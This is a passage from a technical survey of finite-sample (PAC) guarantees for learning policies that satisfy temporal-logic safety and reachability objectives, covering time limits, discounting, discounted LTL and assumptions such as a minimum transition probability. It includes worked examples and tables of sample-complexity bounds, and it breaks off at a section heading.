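Finally, the transition probabilities must never change. The algorithms combine data from all earlier runs, which is sound only if old and new data come from the same environment. But brakes wear, sensors age and other drivers change their habits. If the environment changes before the learner's policies become optimal, the theorem does not apply.

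The negative theorem still holds when these idealizations are relaxed. Its examples are finite, fully observable, resettable and unchanging, so any broader class of environments that includes them is at least as hard to learn.

The theorem also applies when the policy is a neural network, because it covers every procedure that turns a finite number of samples into a policy. The positive results are harder to extend to neural networks. The learners of Xuan and Wang and of Chang and Bansal keep a table in which each update changes only one entry, and their proofs require the learner to visit every relevant entry infinitely often. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the values of states that the learner did not visit. Researchers have known since the 1990s that this kind of learning can diverge when a fitted function replaces the table. Palasamudram et al. and Majumdar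 et al. instead count transitions between individual states, which is impractical for the large or continuous inputs that lead developers to use a network.

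## Changing the objective: time limits and discounting

Engineers who need a finite-sample guarantee and know nothing about the transition probabilities have to replace their objective with a learnable one. They can set a time limit, or they can keep the infinite run and give later events less weight, which is called discounting. A time limit barely changes the meaning of most safety requirements, but learning a policy that meets aviation standards still takes an impractical number of missions. Discounting shortens the part of the run that matters, sometimes so much that the best policy for the discounted objective performs badly on the original one.

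### Setting a time limit

With a limit of $H$ steps, "always stay safe" becomes "stay safe for $H$ steps", and "eventually reach the goal" becomes "reach the goal within $H$ steps". Both are finitary, so the reward construction described earlier applies. It needs only one extra bit of state, which records whether the machine has failed or arrived. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 on first arrival, and the reward for safety is 1 at step $H$ if there has been no failure.

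A deadline can change which policy is best. In the four-state example, $a_1$ reaches the goal half the time, while $a_2$ leads to a waiting state from which each try succeeds with probability $p$. Without a deadline, $a_2$ is always better, but with one, it is better only if there is time for more than about $0.69/p$ tries. That is 69 tries if $p$ is 0.01 and 693,000 if $p$ is one in a million. The best policy may also depend on how much time is left. A delivery robot with an hour left can take the long way round, but with a minute left its best chance may be a risky shortcut.

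If safety is required only through step $H$, the policy is not penalized for failures after that. An aircraft that is undamaged but out of fuel in mid-air at step $H$ still satisfies the formula. The specification should therefore also require the run to end in a state that is safe to stay in, such as parked with the engines off.

Endless tasks lose more of their meaning under a time limit. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that on a finite run $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,p$ and $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,p$ both mean only that $p$ holds at the end. A robot that should keep returning to an office could then satisfy the formula even if it stayed away until the last step. The engineer has to write the intended interval into the formula, such as requiring the robot to visit the office at least once in every 600 steps.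 Most safety requirements lose nothing under a time limit, because the original target was already a rate over a finite amount of operation.

### How many episodes a time limit requires

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that about $|S|\,|A|\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the number given earlier, are enough for any $\varepsilon$. This matches the known lower bound, and *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the optimal rate. Each episode has $H$ steps, so the learner observes about $|S|\,|A|\,H^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions.

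That bound allows a reward of up to 1 at every step and transition probabilities that change from step to step. A satisfaction probability in an unchanging environment is easier, because a run earns at most 1 in total and the transition probabilities stay the same. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) proves that about $|S|^9|A|^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough under these two assumptions, however large $H$ is. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about $|S|\,|A|/\varepsilon^2 + |S|^8|A|^3/\varepsilon$, where the first term matches the lower bound.

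The pair of environments from the impossibility proof shows how the number of episodes needed can be independent of $H$. As noted earlier, every policy is near-optimal there if the system leaves the waiting state within $H$ steps with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If that probability is larger, the system leaves in each episode spent waiting with probability above $\varepsilon$, so a few times $1/\varepsilon$ episodes are enough to find the right action. A longer mission gives the learner more time to observe a rare event as well as giving the event more time to cause harm. Each episode still lasts $H$ steps, so one episode of a ten-hour mission takes ten hours of real or simulated operation.

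The table compares the bounds for 1,000 states, 10 actions, 360,000 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The third row is an older bound that Zhou and colleagues list for comparison.

| Bound on the number of episodes | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | $5 \times 10^{24}$ |
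| $\lvert S\rvert^9\lvert A\rvert^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Zhang, Ji and Du | $10^{34}$ |
| $(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2 + \lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon)\log H$ | Older bound | $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2 + \lvert S\rvert^8\lvert A\rvert^3/\varepsilon$ | Zhou and colleagues | $10^{29}$ |

The two bounds without $H$ are the largest because they contain high powers of $|S|$ instead. In the newest bound, the $|S|^8$ term is the larger one until $\varepsilon$ falls below $10^{-23}$. In this example, accepting a factor of $\log H$ gives a far smaller bound, since $\log H$ is only about 13. Zhou and colleagues name reducing the $|S|^8$ term as the main open question.

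The theorems without $H$, as stated, do not cover staying safe, because they assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. "Reach the goal within $H$ steps" fits this assumption, but the reward for staying safe arrives at step $H$ and so depends on the time step. Adding the time step to the state would satisfy the assumption, but it multiplies $|S|$ by $H$. The proofs may well extend to safety, since staying safe is the opposite of reaching a failure.

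Zhang and colleagues have a result that suits safety better. Charge a cost of 1 for the first failure, and let $c^*$ be the failure probability of the best policy. After $K$ episodes, the regret is then at most about

$$\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,H^2 K c^*} + |S|\,|A|\,H^2.$$

If the best policy fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the average regret falls to about $\varepsilon$ after $|S|\,|A|\,H^2/\varepsilon$ episodes. The number of episodes therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, which means far fewer episodes when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$.

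Even $1/\varepsilon$ is too much for the strictest targets. Suppose one policy never fails and another fails on one mission in a billion. The second policy gets through $n$ missions without a failure with probability $(1-10^{-9})^n$, which falls to 5 per cent only when

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^9.$$

Although the objective is learnable in the formal sense, a learner needs about three billion failure-free missions to tell the two apart with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand aircraft that each fly 300 ten-hour missions a year would take 10,000 years to complete them.

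### What a discount factor leaves out

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards from step 917 onwards add less than 0.01 in total, by the bound given earlier. A machine that makes ten decisions a second reaches that step after 92 seconds, so on a ten-hour flight, rewards after the first minute and a half have almost no effect on the objective. An event on the last step of that flight keeps half its undiscounted weight only if $1-\gamma$ is about two in a million.

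Reaching the goal at step $k$ gives a return of $\gamma^k$, so a discounted objective can favor a faster policy that succeeds less often. Suppose one policy always succeeds after 500 steps, and another succeeds immediately half the time and otherwise never. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first has an expected return of $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$ and the second has 0.5, so a perfect learner selects the second policy. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the first policy's return rises to about 0.61, and the learner selects it instead. The two returns are equal at $\gamma \approx 0.9986$.

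The effect can be worse for safety. A common discounted version of $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ gives a run the value $1-\gamma^n$ if it first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails. Suppose one policy is certain to crash at step 1,000, while another crashes immediately with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays safe forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first policy scores 0.99996 and the second 0.999, so the learner should prefer the policy that is certain to crash. The order reverses only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.993.

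### Why nobody can choose the discount factor in advance

In any finite environment, if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, a policy that maximizes discounted value also maximizes the probability of reaching the goal. There are only finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, and the discounted value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two such curves either coincide or cross finitely many times, so the ranking of policies stays the same after the last crossing. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value of reaching the goal approaches the probability of reaching it, so the policy at the top of the final ranking also maximizes that probability. Above some threshold, every discounted-optimal policy is at the top of this final ranking. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) call that threshold the Blackwell discount factor in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted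 MDPs*. Among policies equally likely to reach the goal, discounting favors the faster one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property to find the shortest policies among those most likely to succeed.

In the four-state example, the threshold is easy to calculate. Leaving out the first step, which both actions share, $a_1$ is worth $1/2$ and $a_2$ is worth

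$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k p(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The second value is larger exactly when $\gamma > 1/(1+p)$. If $p$ is 0.1, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 is high enough. If $p$ is 0.005, the same $\gamma$ is too low and leads to $a_1$, the wrong action. For any $\gamma$ an engineer picks beforehand, a small enough $p$ makes it too low.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, calculate a safe value of $\gamma$ from the number of states, the largest reward and a common denominator of the transition probabilities. They note that no bound is possible without an assumption like the one about the denominator. A learner that only has samples does not know the denominator. The safe value can also be extremely close to 1. In some environments with $n$ states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ has to be of the order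 of $2^{n/3}$, or about a billion for 90 states. They add that some learning methods need a number of samples proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999999 multiplies the number of samples those methods need by $10^{12}$.

A better reward function would not remove the difficulty. Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that no translation of reachability or safety into discounted rewards keeps the optimal policy for all transition probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues note that no translation keeps near-optimal policies either. If one did, the PAC guarantee for discounted reward would carry over to reachability, which is impossible. Many methods for LTL leave the choice of $\gamma$ to the user. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) lists the lack of any clear way to set such parameters as one of two reasons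 why methods with optimality guarantees are impractical.

A learner can instead adjust $\gamma$ as data arrive. Raising it towards 1 during training gives convergence in the limit. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, give a stronger result for long-run average reward, assuming the learner can sample from any state. Their algorithm uses confidence intervals computed from the data to set the effective horizon. The number of samples it needs depends on the span, a measure of how much more a good starting state is worth than a bad one. The learner does not need to know the span, but without it nobody can calculate the number of samples in advance.

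Aiming directly for a policy that is optimal for every $\gamma$ near 1 can make the task even harder. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes an environment with one unknown parameter $\theta$, in which a different policy becomes optimal when $\theta$ is exactly 0. No amount of data can confirm that $\theta$ is exactly 0, so the learner cannot tell which policy is optimal, even though each value of $\theta$ has only one optimal policy.

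### Temporal logics with discounting

Discounted LTL keeps the syntax of LTL but attaches a factor $\lambda$ below 1 to each temporal operator. A run then gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. In the version that Alur and colleagues studied in 2023, the main rules are:

- $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,p$ is worth $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first holds at step $n$, and 0 if it never holds.
- $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\,p$ is worth $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails.
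- A conjunction is worth the smaller of its two parts.

They proved that every formula of this logic is PAC-learnable. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest discount factor in the formula, everything after step $\log\varepsilon/\log\lambda_{\max}$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\lambda_{\max} = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this cutoff is 459 steps. Their general algorithm treats each history of labels as a separate state, so even one proposition over 459 steps gives about $10^{138}$ states.

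If every operator has the same $\lambda$, a much smaller construction works. Alur and colleagues turn the formula into a reward machine, the kind of finite-state device described earlier, which assigns rewards as it reads the run. The total discounted reward equals the formula's score, so any standard algorithm can learn from it. If the operators have different values of $\lambda$, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one of their examples, the longer the system has waited in one state, the longer it should stay in another, so the policy would need a counter with no upper limit.

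The scores do not always agree with the original formulas. For the warehouse robot's $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,g \wedge \mathsf{G}_\lambda\,\neg o$ with $\lambda = 0.99$, reaching the target at step 20 and never touching an obstacle scores $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Reaching it at step 20 and first hitting an obstacle at step 200 scores the same, because the safety part is still 0.87 and the total score is the smaller of the two parts. With the target reached at step 20, a first collision at step 170 or later does not lower the score.

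The pendulum's $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,\mathsf{G}_\lambda\,\textit{up}$ has a similar problem. A run's score is the value of its best unbroken upright stretch, and a stretch of $m$ steps that starts at step $n$ is worth $\lambda^n(1-\lambda^m)$. A pendulum that is upright from step 10 to step 500 and then hangs down forever scores 0.90. One that comes up at step 20 and never falls scores 0.82, although only the second run satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$.

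Geometric LTL, which Michael Littman and others introduced in 2017, gives each operator a random lifetime instead. An operator expires with probability $\theta$ at each step. The formula $\mathsf{G}_\theta\,p$ requires $p$ to hold until the operator expires, and $\mathsf{F}_\theta\,p$ requires $p$ to occur before then. A run's score is the probability that it satisfies the formula under these random lifetimes. For a single operator, this is the same as discounting with $\lambda = 1-\theta$. In a conjunction of two operators, the lifetimes are independent, so the scores multiply. The warehouse robot that collides at step 200 therefore scores $0.82 \times 0.87 \approx 0.71$, less than the 0.82 of a robot that never collides.

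Yang and colleagues used their continuity test to prove that geometric LTL is learnable. Their proof relies on all the operators expiring at the same step, which becomes very rare as operators are added. Alur and colleagues also object that the meaning of nested operators in this logic is unclear.

Yang and colleagues proved the same for discounted reward machines and for a common way of training on LTL formulas, which translates the formula into an automaton and rewards visits to its accepting states. In the 2020 version they analyse, each visit gives a reward of $1-\gamma_1$ and discounts later rewards by $\gamma_1$, while every other step discounts them by $\gamma_2$. This objective is learnable when both factors are fixed. But its best policy has been proved to match the formula's only as the factors approach 1, so the PAC guarantee covers only the substitute objective.

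All the objectives in the next table pass the continuity test. The last column shows the number of steps after which the proofs guarantee that the rest of the run can change the score by at most 0.01.

| Objective | Setting | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with a time limit | Limit of $H$ steps | $H$ |
| Discounted reward or reward machine | $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards up to 1 | 917 |
| Discounted LTL | $\lambda_{\max} = 0.99$ | 459 |
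| Geometric LTL, one operator | $\theta = 0.01$ | 459 |
| Geometric LTL, two operators | $\theta = 0.01$ for both | about 46,000 |

Discounting does not make every objective learnable. The continuity test applies to objectives that average a score over runs, but some measures of risk are not averages of this kind. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) includes an impossibility proof for certain utility functions that treat outcomes below some level as infinitely bad. Such an outcome determines which policy is best however small its probability, and no fixed number of samples can rule it out. A requirement of zero probability of disaster therefore has no finite-sample guarantee, even with discounting.

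In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build a reward machine for STL, the extension of LTL described earlier. The machine stores its position in the formula and a few clock readings instead of the whole history. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but this result is useful only where some policy can avoid violations altogether, which is rare outside a simulator. In simulations, their learner satisfied long specifications more often than earlier methods did.

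### Checking that the substitute still expresses the demand

Before any training, an engineer can test a substitute objective by using it to score a few runs whose correct ranking is obvious. These should include a slow success and a quick gamble, an early and a late failure, a machine that never moves, and a run that goes wrong just after the time limit. This test would catch both the collision at step 200 and the pendulum that falls at step 500. If the substitute ranks two runs incorrectly, a learner that optimizes it well will find policies that exploit the mistake.

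The engineer can also vary the time limit or the discount factor and see whether the learned policy changes. Testing several time limits does not necessarily require new data for each one. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* compares bounds in which one set of exploratory episodes can be used for $M$ reward functions, and the number of episodes grows only with powers of $\log M$. If the policy changes, the choice of parameter matters and someone has to justify it. But an unchanged policy does not show that the choice is unimportant. In the four-state example with $p$ at one in a million, the learner picks the wrong action at discount factors of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999.

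A policy can also score well in training and still violate the requirement often. STL robustness measures the margin by which a run satisfies a formula, and many methods use it as the reward. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai warn that maximizing average robustness may favour a policy that does extremely well on a few runs and violates the formula on many others. They therefore train for the probability of satisfaction and use average robustness only as an extra measure. Whatever the training objective, an evaluation should report how often the policy meets the original requirement over a full mission.

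For simple objectives, a score on the substitute implies a bound on the original. The discounted value of reaching a goal is never higher than the probability of reaching it, so a policy that scores 0.95 reaches the goal at least 95 per cent of the time. Safety is less convenient. Let $w$ be a policy's expected score for $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\,\textit{safe}$. A failure at or before step $H$ lowers a run's score by at least $\lambda^H$, so

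$$\Pr(\text{failure within } H \text{ steps}) \le \frac{1-w}{\lambda^H}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$ and a mission of 1,000 steps, dividing by $\lambda^H$ multiplies the shortfall $1-w$ by 23,000. A score of 0.9999 then gives a bound above 1, which provides no information about the risk. For a ten-hour flight of 360,000 steps, setting $1-\lambda$ to 1/360,000 reduces the multiplier to 2.7. But proving a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ then requires a score within about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ of 1, which is more accuracy than is needed with the time limit that discounting was supposed to replace.

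## Adding knowledge of the environment

An engineer who wants to keep the original objective can instead give the learner a number from which it can calculate how long to wait for a rare event. In the pair of environments from the impossibility proof, the learner failed because it had no way to calculate how long to wait for the first departure from the waiting state. If it were given that the departure probability $p$ was at least one in a thousand, it could calculate before sampling that a few thousand tries would be enough to see a departure with high probability. Researchers have proposed several such numbers, all of which make infinite-horizon objectives learnable, but their values are hard to determine for a real machine.

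### A floor under the transition probabilities

The simplest of these numbers is the minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability in the environment. Transitions may still be impossible, but none has a probability strictly between 0 and $p_{\min}$. If a transition exists, $n$ tries of its state and action all miss it with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. To see it at least once with 99.9 per cent confidence, the learner needs

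$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

samples of that state and action. This is about 690 if $p_{\min}$ is 0.01 and 6.9 million if it is $10^{-6}$. After that many tries, the learner can treat a successor state it has never seen as impossible.

A learner has to make this judgement for many transitions at once, so each gets only a share of the permitted error. The resulting increase in samples is modest. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01 and a total error of 0.001, each possible transition's share is about $10^{-9}$, and the number of samples needed rises from 690 to about 2,060.

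Knowing $p_{\min}$ is much less useful for predicting how long a task takes. Suppose a machine must pass ten stages in a row, each with probability 0.1, and any failure sends it back to the start. Every transition has probability at least 0.1, yet the machine needs about 11 billion steps on average. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) gives the general worst-case bound on the average time to reach a goal as $(1/p_{\min})^{|S|}$, which is exponential in the number of states. A sample size calculated in advance from $p_{\min}$ alone has to allow for such environments.

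Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues published an algorithm in 2014 with a PAC guarantee for reachability when $p_{\min}$ is known. It samples a state-action pair a fixed number of times $m$, averages the observed bounds on the value, and only then updates its estimate. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger calculated how long the first update would take. A toy example with one random choice needs more than $10^9$ steps, and a standard benchmark with 272 states needs about $10^{338}$.

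### Counting, bounding and closing loops

Ashok and colleagues also assume a known $p_{\min}$, but their algorithm builds a partial model of the environment and can use it after only a few samples. It works as follows:

1. Simulate runs from the starting state and count how often each action in each state led to each successor.
2. Turn the counts into cautious estimates of the transition probabilities.
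3. Look for sets of states in which a run could stay for ever, and test whether they really have no exit.
4. Calculate a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the best probability of reaching the goal from each state.
5. If the two bounds at the starting state are still too far apart, simulate more runs, preferring actions that look promising under the current bounds.

For step 2, let $n$ be the number of times the learner has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $n_t$ the number of times this led to state $t$. The estimate is the observed frequency minus a safety margin that comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value:

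$$\hat P(s,a,t) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{n_t}{n} - c\right), \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $\delta'$ is the share of the permitted error for this transition.

These estimates add up to less than 1, so some probability is left over. The lower bound treats all of it as failure, and the upper bound treats all of it as success:

$$L(s,a) = \sum_t \hat P(s,a,t)\,L(t), \qquad U(s,a) = \sum_t \hat P(s,a,t)\,U(t) + \Big(1-\sum_t \hat P(s,a,t)\Big).$$

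The algorithm then gives each state the bounds of its best action and repeats the calculation until information from the goal has spread through the model.

Suppose an action leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise, but the learner reaches the goal only once in five tries. With $\delta' = 0.1$, the margin $c$ is 0.48, so the estimates are 0 for the goal and $0.8 - 0.48 = 0.32$ for the dead end. If the learner already knows that the dead end has value 0, the action's upper bound falls to 0.68. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05, and the interval for the action's value is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

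Step 3 is needed because loops can hold the upper bound at 1. If two states lead only to each other, each keeps an upper bound of 1 because the other's is 1. A set of states and actions within which a run can circulate forever is called an end component. The algorithm must try each action that seems to stay inside such a set, at least $\ln\delta'/\ln(1-p_{\min})$ times each, before it accepts that none of them has a hidden exit. It then lowers the upper bound of the whole set to that of the best action leading out, or to 0 if there is none.

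Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary for rare events. If $p$ in the four-state example is one in a million, the exit from the waiting state will probably occur within a few million tries, but its estimate stays at 0 until $c$ falls below $p$. With $\delta' = 0.001$, that takes about 3.5 trillion tries. Intervals that adapt to small probabilities reduce this to roughly a multiple of $1/p$.

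### An interval of unknown width

The user can stop this algorithm at any time and get an interval that contains the optimal value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The width depends on the samples, and in the worst case the interval runs from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues describe this option as accepting whatever accuracy the data support. Ashok and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable schedule of simulations, the algorithm almost surely reaches any width the user requests, but they call the number of simulations infeasibly large.

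Unlike the upper bound, the lower bound of the interval counts only transitions that the learner has observed, so a hidden transition cannot make it too high. If the objective is to reach a goal, the lower bound is the one that matters to an approver, because some policy is at least that good. The learner can find such a policy by following the actions that produced the bound.

For safety, the useful bound is the upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. It starts at 1 and can fall only after the algorithm has concluded that a run can stay in some set of states forever without failing. When the learner has only samples and $p_{\min}$, that conclusion depends entirely on $p_{\min}$, so a claim of permanent safety is only as reliable as the evidence for that value.

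Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, some of them games with an opponent. With only $p_{\min}$, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on six problems and still had width 1 on five. They then gave the algorithm the number of successors of each action as well, so that it could detect when it had observed them all. The width fell below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems. On a version of the Dining Philosophers problem with 956 states, the width fell from 1 to 0 at the reported precision.

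A learner that knows the full transition graph knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It no longer has to infer that an exit does not exist from never having observed it, but the number of samples it needs still cannot be set in advance. The two environments from the impossibility proof can be changed so that, on leaving the waiting state, one action leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and to the bad state with probability 0.1, while the other action does the reverse. They then have the same graph but still differ in which action is better. The optimal value is 0.9 in both, and any policy's two values still add up to 1, so no policy is within 0.3 of optimal in both. The learner must again wait to observe departures, which takes about $1/p$ samples, and $p$ is unknown.

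The graph does provide a reliable stopping rule. Because the learner knows that departures are possible, it keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough. Without any such knowledge, no learner can both announce success in every environment and nearly always be right.

### Looking at the data more than once

A standard 95 per cent confidence interval is valid when the number of samples is fixed in advance and the interval is calculated once. A learner that recalculates the interval after each batch and stops when it looks narrow enough has many chances to stop on one that misses the true value. The same problem arises when a developer checks the results every week until they pass.

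Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show how serious the problem can be. For the standard kinds of interval, they prove that there are transition probabilities for which an endless series of intervals will, with probability 1, miss the true value at some point. The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that are all correct together with high probability. For a true probability $q$, the two guarantees are

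$$\text{ordinary intervals: for every } t,\ \Pr(q \in C_t) \ge 1-\delta; \qquad \text{confidence sequence: } \Pr(q \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

One way to get the stronger guarantee is to divide the permitted error among the inspections. Ashok and colleagues allow an error of $\delta/2^i$ at the $i$-th inspection. This is sound because the shares add up to $\delta$, but they shrink quickly. By the twentieth inspection, the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the interval's width has grown by 13.9, compared with 6.5 if the shares shrink like $1/i^2$.

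Better confidence sequences also use the fact that successive estimates share most of their data. Their width after $t$ samples is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\log t + \log(1/\delta)}{t}},$$

and $\log\log t$ is only about 3 after a billion samples. The price of being allowed to look at any time is therefore small.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmarks, averaging ten runs of each. On geometric average, the method of Ashok and colleagues needed 50 times as many samples as the best method for each benchmark. The best single method overall needed 1.3 times as many, so switching to it would reduce the number of samples by a factor of about 38. This method tests possible values of an action directly, without first estimating each transition probability. In all of these tests, the learner was given the transition graph. A learner that knows only $p_{\min}$ must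 first use some of its samples and error budget to find the graph.

### Measures of how long success takes

Other approaches assume an upper limit on how long a policy takes to reach its long-run behaviour. The learner can then stop each run at that limit and use methods designed for runs of fixed length.

**Mixing time.** Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the reduction of LTL to reachability described earlier, in which the policy has to reach a target set of states. Let $V_t(s)$ be the probability that the optimal policy reaches this set from state $s$ within $t$ steps, and $V(s)$ the probability that it ever does. The $\varepsilon$-state-value mixing time is

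$$T = \min\{t : |V_t(s) - V(s)| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every state } s\}.$$

The algorithm treats a state as "known" once the learner has visited it often enough to estimate its transitions to within about $\varepsilon/(|S|T)$. It repeatedly plans a $T$-step policy that tries to reach either the target set or an unknown state. Each such policy is either already close to optimal or has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm returns a policy within $3\varepsilon$ of optimal after a number of steps polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The size of the formula's automaton adds to the computing time but not to the number of samples.

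In an eight-state example with $T = 15$, a target accuracy of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps. Its policy had been optimal since step 204,468, but the algorithm needed the remaining steps to establish this. Ashok and colleagues object that the mixing time is at least as hard to compute as the value to be learned. Fu and Topcu suggest starting with $T = 1$ and raising it gradually, but the learner then cannot determine when $T$ is large enough, so only convergence in the limit is guaranteed.

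**Recurrence time.** *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) removed the need to know the graph. Under a fixed memoryless policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. The policy's $\varepsilon$-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run has visited every state of such a set twice. The MDP's $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$ is the largest of these times over all deterministic memoryless policies, so one slow policy can make $T$ large even if the best policy is fast.

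Their algorithm pretends that any action it has tried fewer than $k$ times leads straight to success. The planner is therefore drawn to unfamiliar actions until it has tried them $k$ times. When the current policy can reach only familiar states and actions within $T$ steps, the algorithm stops, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of optimal. During learning, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the number of steps on which the current policy is worse than $9\varepsilon$-optimal is at most of the order of

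$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors.

Perez and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a robot must keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. Including the memory for the formula, there were 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, they calculated that $k$ must be about 71 million samples for each pair of state and action, or 3.4 billion for all 48 pairs. The program took about 40 minutes and guaranteed only that the policy was within 0.3 of the best. But every policy it returned was optimal, which suggests that $k$ was much larger than necessary.

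The grid also shows how much is lost by calculating $T$ from $p_{\min}$. Perez and colleagues prove that

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

The smallest transition probability in the grid is 0.2, so the bound is about 22 billion steps, although the true recurrence time is 19.

Kueffner and colleagues list this algorithm among those whose proofs are flawed because of repeated inspection. As Perez and colleagues describe it, however, the algorithm estimates each action's probabilities only once, after exactly $k$ tries, so the objection does not seem to apply.

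**Expected conditional distance.** Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee introduced this quantity for reachability in 2024. Among the policies with the best chance of reaching the goal, take the one that gets there soonest, and average its number of steps over the runs that succeed. If a known number $L$ is at least this average, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the successful runs take longer than $L/\varepsilon$ steps. The learner can therefore ignore everything after

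$$H = \frac{2(L+1)}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, at a cost of at most $\varepsilon/2$ in value, and use the other $\varepsilon/2$ for ordinary learning error. For $L = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the cut-off is 2,040 steps.

Any finite-horizon learner can then take over. With four states and two actions, the older finite-horizon bound from the previous section gives about 107,000 episodes of 2,040 steps, or 220 million steps, ignoring constants. Asadi and colleagues extended the idea to games in which two players learn separately and hide their states from each other. Ignoring logarithms, their bound is on the order of $|S|^3|A|L^7/\varepsilon^{10}$, or $10^{27}$ steps for the same numbers.

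The distance is harder to define when there is an opponent. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, the opponent can end the game at once, which gives the goal-seeking player a 0.8 probability of winning, or stall, which gives that player a 0.001 probability of winning at each step. Stalling looks better for the opponent over 100 steps, but an opponent that stalls forever is certain to lose. Several natural definitions of the distance give at most 2 in this game, which would cut the runs off far too early. The definition they adopted gives 1,001.

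The next table compares the quantities in two environments, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The first is the four-state example with $p$ set to one in a million. In the second, a machine follows a fixed 50-step route to its goal, with a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing at each step.

| Quantity | Four-state example | 50-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum transition probability | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
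| Mixing time | 3 million steps | 50 steps |
| Recurrence time | 3 million steps | about 50 steps |
| Expected conditional distance | 1 million steps | 50 steps |

In the four-state example, success depends on a rare event, so learning takes many samples whichever quantity is used. On the 50-step route, the rare event hardly affects the chance of success, and the learner has to look for it only when $p_{\min}$ is used.

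### Does anyone know these numbers?

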